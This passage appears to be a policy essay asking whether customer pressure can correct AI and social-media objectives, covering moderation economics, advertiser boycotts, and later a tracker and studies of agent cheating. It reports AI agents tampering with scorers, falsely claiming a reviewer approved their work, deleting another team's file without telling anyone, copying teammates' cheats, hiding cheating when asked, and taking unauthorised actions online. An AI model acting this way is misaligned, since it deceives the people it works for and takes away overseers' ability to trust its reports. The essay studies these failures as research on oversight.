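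Jiménez-Durán then told each of 3,000 Twitter users one of two figures for the share of hateful tweets the company acted against, 3.6% or 9.1%. Both groups wanted almost the same amount of money to give up social media for a week ($33.7 and $33.6). He concludes that Twitter's moderation could maximize both profit and welfare, but only if harms outside the platform are small. Research on hate crimes suggests that those harms may not be small.

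Much less is known about λ. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues point out that there is no good causal evidence on how advertisers' demand responds to toxicity. The average price of a thousand ads on Twitter fell from about $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024, which they take as a sign that the response may be small. But X's ad revenue in 2024 was still far below its 2022 level, so the recovery in price is weak evidence of how many advertisers stayed away.

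### Would subscribers do better?

If selling attention causes the problem, charging users instead might remove it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, argue that an ad-funded platform can profit from content that harms its users if the content keeps them on the site. Unless people stay mainly because everyone else is there, a subscription platform has no such incentive, because harm reduces what people will pay. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024), in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*, also find that users are better off under subscriptions, in a model where some people overestimate how informative ads are.

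Liu, Yildirim and Zhang (2021) reach a more complicated result in *Social Media, Content Moderation, and Technology*. In their model, users range in extremeness from 0 to 1. Users get a value of up to v from reading posts, but dislike posts more extreme than their own views. More extreme users also get more out of posting. An ad-funded platform earns the same amount from each user, so it tries to keep as many as possible. A subscription platform also chooses a fee.

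Take the case where nobody gains anything from posting and v is 0.24. The platforms, and a planner who wanted to maximise users' total welfare, would remove every post above these points on the scale:

| Who decides | Formula | Most extreme post allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ad-funded platform | √(2v) | 0.69 |
| Planner | √v | 0.49 |
| Subscription platform | √(2v/3) | 0.40 |

The ad-funded platform is too lenient because it keeps users who make it less enjoyable for others but still add to its audience. The subscription platform is too strict because removing users lets it charge the rest more.

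This order holds only when both platforms moderate. If people care more about posting, a subscription platform stops moderating sooner than an ad-funded one, because its fee has already driven away many milder users and those who remain mind extreme posts less. Liu and colleagues give the example of Gab, a subscription site with a far-right audience. Subscriptions can therefore protect customers from content they dislike, but they give a platform no reason to remove content that its customers enjoy but that harms others.

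The business model also affects how good a platform wants its moderation software to be. Liu and colleagues find that a subscription platform always prefers perfect software if it costs nothing extra. When users don't much mind having a post removed, an ad-funded platform may prefer software that makes mistakes, because some extreme users slip through and stay. This finding is a reason to be sceptical when a company blames its technology for every failure, though it doesn't show that any company has deliberately kept its software poor.

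Advertisers in this model pay a fixed amount per user and don't care what appears on the site, so the results describe the two business models without brand-safety pressure. To check the results, Liu and colleagues had people rate the written policies of 103 social media sites. Ad-funded sites tended to have less restrictive policies, and the only two sites without moderation relied mainly on subscriptions. Both findings fit the model, but a written policy is a poor guide to what a platform removes.

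### The cases compared

The table gives the highest level of change that followed each episode, whatever caused it.

| Case | Revenue at risk | Concentration of buyers | Highest level of change | Durability | Rival causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, 2017 | 0.3% to 1.7% of Alphabet's expected revenue | About 250 advertisers; share of YouTube's revenue unknown | 4: some extremist videos barred from recommendations | Ad rules grew stricter; no data on recommendations | Terrorist attacks, governments |
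| YouTube, January 2019 | No large boycott under way | Does not apply | 4: demotion of borderline content | Conspiracy recommendations fell, then partly recovered | Press, lawmakers, staff |
| YouTube, February 2019 | No estimate; under $8,000 of ads on the videos | A few famous brands | 4: fewer recommendations of some videos of children | Unknown | Press, outside researchers |
| Facebook, 2020 | About $200 million in one month | Low: top 100 supplied 6% to 16% of ad revenue | 4: demotion of QAnon groups, then removal | Meta ended most demotions of suspected violations in 2025 | Election, violence, civil rights audit |
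| X, from 2022 | More than half of ad revenue | High: depended on large brands | 4: reduced reach for some hateful posts | Little outside data after mid-2023 | Musk's own speech policy |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Unknown; many subscribers threatened to cancel | Very low: individual subscribers | 5 in effect: return to a model with earlier rewards | OpenAI brought GPT-4o back in August, then retired it in 2026 | Public mockery, OpenAI's own tests |
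| Grok's images, 2026 | No visible withdrawal | Large brands had mostly left | 4: filter on edited photos | Reporters still obtained such images weeks later | Governments, press |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | No visible departures | Businesses supplied over half of revenue | 5: scores that depend on how agents complete tasks | Too early to tell | OpenAI's own security, industry criticism |

The size of the loss does not match the level of change. X lost by far the largest share of its revenue but went no further up the scale than Facebook, where the boycott barely affected growth. OpenAI changed how it scores its agents while customers were buying more. But there are only eight episodes, all of which made the news, and each has at least one other plausible cause. The table would miss advertisers' influence on a platform that tightened its rules early enough to prevent a boycott.

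Madio and Quinn's model helps explain some of the pattern. Platforms usually offered advertisers better controls first, as one would expect if a filter is the cheapest way to reduce λ. In 2017, for example, YouTube announced such controls months before it restricted any recommendations.

The concentration of buyers matters because a platform with many advertisers can more easily replace the worried ones. Madio and Quinn's model leaves this out because it assumes that unsafe content does the same damage to every advertiser, though they acknowledge that a clothing brand may worry more than a betting company. Facebook could sell the boycotters' space to less worried businesses, so the boycotters' high λ had little effect on the price. Twitter had fewer such businesses to sell to, but its new owner was willing to lose money.

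The model also has no recommender system, and every user sees all the content. A personalised feed shows hateful posts mostly to people who respond to them, so φ can be positive for the audience that matters to the platform even if most of its users dislike hate speech.

Finally, λ depends partly on publicity. A newspaper investigation raises it for every brand at once, and it falls when reporters move on or when advertisers start to fear lawsuits more than bad press. A profit-maximising platform that tightened its rules because λ rose will loosen them when λ falls back below rφ, even if the content is as harmful as before.

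## Would customer pressure work on more capable systems?

When an AI agent goes wrong, it often harms the business that pays for it. Advertisers on YouTube and Facebook usually had less at stake. As agents take on longer tasks with less supervision, their faults could do far more harm to the customer. That gives customers a motive to demand better behaviour, though whether they can get it depends on other factors.

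### Five conditions

The cases so far suggest that a customer's threat to leave can correct a system's objective if:

1. the customer can see the fault
2. the fault hurts the customer, and not only somebody else
3. the customer can switch to another supplier or do without
4. the customer matters to the seller's income
5. the seller can fix the cause of the fault and doesn't just hide the symptom

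Facebook's boycotters in 2020 lacked the first and fourth conditions, because the points system behind the feed was secret and other advertisers took the space they left. X's large advertisers mattered to its income, but Musk was prepared to lose that income, so customer pressure also requires a seller who wants to keep the money.

Business buyers of AI have one advantage over the advertisers in Madio and Quinn's model, because they have no audience to lose when the seller makes its product safer.

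### Cheating hurts the buyer

The case for customer pressure is strongest for reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to pass a check without doing the task properly. Nobody wants to pay for software that passes its tests only because an agent altered them. The public also has an interest in stopping reward hacking, since agents that will do anything for a score may attack outsiders to get it, as OpenAI's did in July.

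Buyers can now compare how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it reports cheating rates for agents running on 20 models. Faisal (2026) describes the method in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Gray Swan wrote 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and ran each variant five times. It counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scorer, reached the goal in a way that defeated the task's purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free up space in file storage shared by several teams, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

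| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | Google | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

(Open-weight models are ones that anyone can download and run.)

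A company that gave 1,000 tasks like these to the best model would expect about 8 cases of cheating, compared with 628 from the worst. Most office work probably offers fewer temptations to cheat than these scenarios, which were written to reveal cheating. The estimates are also rough. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance.

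Cheating also happens in real use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 coding-agent sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting success in around 2% of them. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. At that rate, a firm that ran 500 sessions a week would have about ten such cases weekly.

Developers can evidently reduce the rate of cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and every Gemini 4 model did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Flash is a cheaper product. These improvements came before the tracker existed, so its publication can't explain them. Customer complaints or the companies' own safety work might.

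The most hopeful version of the argument is that customer demand for better office software could also make AI safer. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. If training cheating out of commercial agents also prevents the serious misbehaviour, customers who insist on a product that works will be paying for a large part of AI safety. Competition would then push every developer in the same direction. Zico Kolter, who co-founded Gray Swan, hopes for such a "race to the top", according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

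### Large buyers and their alternatives

AI companies depend on their largest customers much more than Facebook did. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, Kharazian (2026) uses data from Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for businesses, and finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. If customers who supply a tenth of that 80% left, the two companies would lose 8% of this revenue. Facebook's 100 largest advertisers supplied at most 16% of its revenue. The heaviest users of AI spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month, so they also have good reason to check what they are getting.

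Many business customers can switch quickly. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, reports that businesses in Ramp's data seem ready to switch back and forth between laboratories as each releases new models. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology firms, and the data leave out many large corporations, which may switch more slowly.

A company that has built its own systems around one supplier's tools has more to rebuild before it can leave. In an August survey, 52 of the 75 enterprises that used OpenAI's tools for building agents had made them their main platform, and 17 of the 45 that used Anthropic's tools had made those their main platform (Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). These are small samples, and the survey did not measure how long a change would take. The delivery company DoorDash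 told congressional investigators that replacing one AI model inside a larger system could take six months, but that it could abandon most of its other uses of such models almost immediately.

Customers may also have no better supplier to switch to. OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest cheating rates, so a buyer who won't accept a rate of 8% can choose only between those two. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies have traced recent misbehaviour to the same part of their training, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Switching between them punishes a company only for being worse than its rival, so it does nothing about a fault they share.

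### What buyers have chosen so far

The tracker is only days old, so nobody can yet know whether it will change what businesses buy. Businesses' earlier choices suggest that other things mattered more to them.

Chang (2026), in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*, reports that OpenAI was gaining ground in August among the more than 70,000 American companies in Ramp's data, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Сизов recounts that Kharazian attributed OpenAI's gains to a good new model, and Fable 5's disappointing sales to its price and to data-retention rules that regulators had imposed. Anthropic had told users it must keep their data for 30 days. Some customers were therefore penalising Anthropic for something a regulator required.

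GPT-6.2 is a difficult case for optimists about customer pressure. Its Astra version has the lowest cheating rate in the table, but honest behaviour was evidently not enough to sell the model. Its poor reception among customers seems to have contributed to OpenAI's stalled revenue in the autumn. However, buyers had no public ranking of cheating at the time, and they may have had sound objections to other aspects of the model.

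The best evidence on what companies look for in a model comes from an investigation into American businesses' use of Chinese ones. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report that November, based on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American models. Airbnb used them in about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models.

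The two Republican chairmen wanted to show that this was dangerous, and three companies are a small sample. The companies may not have been careless. Airbnb ran its models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. InternetUA reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot did badly in Gray Swan's cheating test, but those results don't show how Airbnb's customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen behave.

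Even so, customers can't threaten to withhold money from a developer they don't pay. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, because the models were free to download. A customer in that position can retrain its own copy, which may solve its own problem but leaves everyone else's copy unchanged.

### Contracts, insurance and audits

Large buyers have options besides leaving. A bank could write a maximum cheating rate into its contract, or demand the right to inspect test results. Such contracts are usually private, and no major AI company appears to have published one with a penalty for cheating. The House chairmen proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from. Buyers might want one because companies don't always disclose this information. Cursor built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, and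 customers learned this only after an independent developer worked it out.

The chairmen also want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. A government that sets such terms uses its power as a customer, but for a public purpose that a private buyer might not share.

Insurers that cover damage by AI agents could charge higher yearly premiums for agents with high cheating rates, so a company would pay for the risk of a rare disaster before one happened. Insurers would need enough past claims to estimate that risk, and unusual new systems have few. This would also depend on the law, because a company has little reason to insure against harm to outsiders that it would never have to pay for. No insurer appears to have published prices that vary with a model's test results, so for now this is more a proposal than evidence.

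Audits have gone further. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic has begun working with outside evaluators who have roughly the same access as an employee. Dario Amodei, who runs the company, wants the law to require this of every leading developer. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private tests to AI developers. But unless its customers insist on a voluntary audit, a company can withdraw from it, as Meta did from its brand-safety audits.

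### Faults that buyers don't see

Cheating can make a product look better. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes tests of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Their average pass rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when the researchers excluded passes that involved cheating. A buyer who chose models by pass rate alone would have rewarded some of the cheating.

Asking the model doesn't reliably help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In December the institute reported that leading models in general were becoming harder to monitor. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both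 overstepping and deception.

User complaints give some idea of what users notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 43.4% of them "overeagerness" and 17.2% destructive actions, but only 1.2% tampering with tests. Tampering may actually be rarer, but users are also less likely to report it because it is much easier to miss than a deleted folder.

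This matters for the fifth condition, that the seller fixes the cause. If a developer trains its models only against the cheating that customers report, the models may learn to avoid that kind and keep the others. Kouremetis found something similar when instructions spelled out the forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more, and the cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own systems.

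Catching each cheat may not be enough in teams of agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see one another's work. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. After seeing a cheat that had been accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A business can therefore reject all the faked work it finds and still have agents that cheat. Only the developer can change the training that produced the cheating, and the business has no easy way to check whether the developer has done so.

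### Harm to other people

Gray Swan's tracker also lists how often a single attempt to get around a model's safeguards produces help with chemical or biological weapons. For biological weapons, the figure is 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A company choosing between them to process invoices should look at the cheating rate, but it gains nothing by checking the weapons figures, because its own staff aren't going to build a weapon. Some customers would care anyway, out of conscience or fear of bad publicity, as many of Facebook's boycotters did, but their own losses wouldn't push them to act.

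The House report describes harm of this kind. Hackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, reportedly using a Chinese open-source tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The banks were vulnerable whether or not they were DeepSeek customers. The report also says that anyone can strip the safeguards from a new model by the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars in computing costs. Once people have copied a model, its developer can't recall it, even if customers complain.

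Customer pressure corrects a seller after something has gone wrong. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, and most of the people it had flattered were no worse off. Customer pressure is much less suitable for a model that could help someone release a disease, because the first failure may do serious harm that withdrawing the model can't undo.

### Models that nobody outside can buy

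A laboratory can use a powerful model for months without selling it. The main model behind the attack on Hugging Face was internal. Anthropic had a similar failure when its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Nolan, the model continued to believe it was in a simulation even after encountering evidence that it had reached the live internet. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker describes the episode as part of a growing problem of control.

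No customer could have threatened to stop buying a model in such a test. The laboratory does have its own reason to correct the model, since an agent that fakes experimental results wastes its researchers' time. In that sense, the laboratory is a well-informed customer of its own model. But like other customers, it tends to overlook harm that falls on someone else. It may also tolerate much misbehaviour from a model that helps it stay ahead of competitors.

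Employees are better placed than customers to press for changes, because they can see what happens inside the company and their employers compete hard for them. Amodei writes that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers "sometimes" have a similar effect. Amodei has an obvious interest in presenting Anthropic as the company that others copy, but he also sells to customers, so one might expect him to give them a larger role than he does.

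### Liability, regulation and restraint

Several steps in the second half of 2026 did slow or restrict AI development, and the stated reasons for them are worth comparing.

| Step | Date | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic pauses training of unreleased models for several weeks | Announced around 1 September | Two incidents reported in late July |
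| California sues OpenAI | November | The same attack on Hugging Face |
| House chairmen propose limits on Chinese models | November | National security |
| Anthropic delays its next model by at least six weeks | November to January | A higher standard of security and alignment |

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and that its product teams stopped developing new features. Nobody gave lost customers as a reason for these changes, which are nearly the opposite of what most customers ask for.

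Amodei says that no incident or credible fear of one prompted the November delay. Anthropic had openly linked its earlier pause to incidents, which makes his claim easier to believe, but there were other influences. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow development. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the announcement also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut and shortly before a new Congress. A reputation for caution might help with politicians, recruits and some customers.

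Competition for customers limits such restraint. Nolan observes that both companies want to look careful without slowing down so much that customers switch to a more capable rival. In a policy adopted in February 2026 and quoted by the technology news site Futurism, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Amodei (2026) warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published before the delay, that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom.

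Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. The delay was mainly meant to improve security and alignment, which this estimate doesn't measure. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve the next. In Lifland's model, continuing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, while the legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for all leading developers would delay it by about two months. Both figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that a law could cause a longer delay than one company's voluntary policy.

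Liability makes a company pay for harm to people who never bought anything from it. Suppose a fault in an agent costs its maker $20 million a year in lost customers. The fault also has a 1% chance each year of doing $20 billion of damage to outsiders, an expected cost of $200 million a year. Fixing it would cost $50 million a year. If customers are the only pressure, the company saves $30 million a year by doing nothing. If it must pay for all the damage, it can expect to save $170 million a year by fixing the fault. But if victims can prove their case only one time in ten, the expected cost of lawsuits falls to $20 million a year, and doing nothing is again cheaper, at $40 million a year in total.

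Hidden faults therefore weaken lawsuits as well as customer pressure. Liability also fails when the damage is more than the company can pay, or when money can't repair it. Regulators can act earlier. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a legal power to block a dangerous model before release, with fines that are based on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. Anthropic isn't a neutral adviser here, because such rules would also bind its competitors.

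Governments also have a record of acting late. According to the House report, a congressional committee warned about equipment from the Chinese company Huawei in 2012. Small American phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Lifland, who supports giving the government power to block models, expects its decisions to be contested because the science of measuring these risks is still poor. A regulator would need much the same tests as buyers and would face many of the same hidden faults, but it could demand access and count harm to everyone.

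### Evidence for either side

Sales and contracts over the next year should provide better evidence than any of these arguments. If customers respond to cheating, models that cheat less should gain sales from rivals of similar price and ability. The shift should be largest among companies that use agents for long, unsupervised work, since they have the most to lose. Contracts that limit cheating, or insurance that costs less for safer models, would also suggest that customers are responding. So would a sharp drop in cheating in the next versions of Grok and Gemini Flash, provided that the companies' staff or sales figures linked it to lost business.

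Sceptics should expect sales to keep following price and performance, even after buyers have had time to read the tracker, and published scores to improve faster than behaviour. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop developers from training on them, but developers can still learn what kind of cheating it looks for. If cheating fell on the tracker but stayed the same in new tests or in records of real work, customer pressure would have improved the score without improving the behaviour.

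The best test would be to compare how much and how quickly developers fix different faults. Customers suffer when a system cheats, but hardly at all when its safeguards against biological weapons are weak. If developers improved both equally, something other than customers' own losses would probably be responsible. If cheating fell quickly and the safeguards improved only after new laws or lawsuits, that would support the view that customers correct what hurts them and little else. The test should also cover the models that laboratories keep for themselves, but outsiders can currently test those only if the laboratories give them access.
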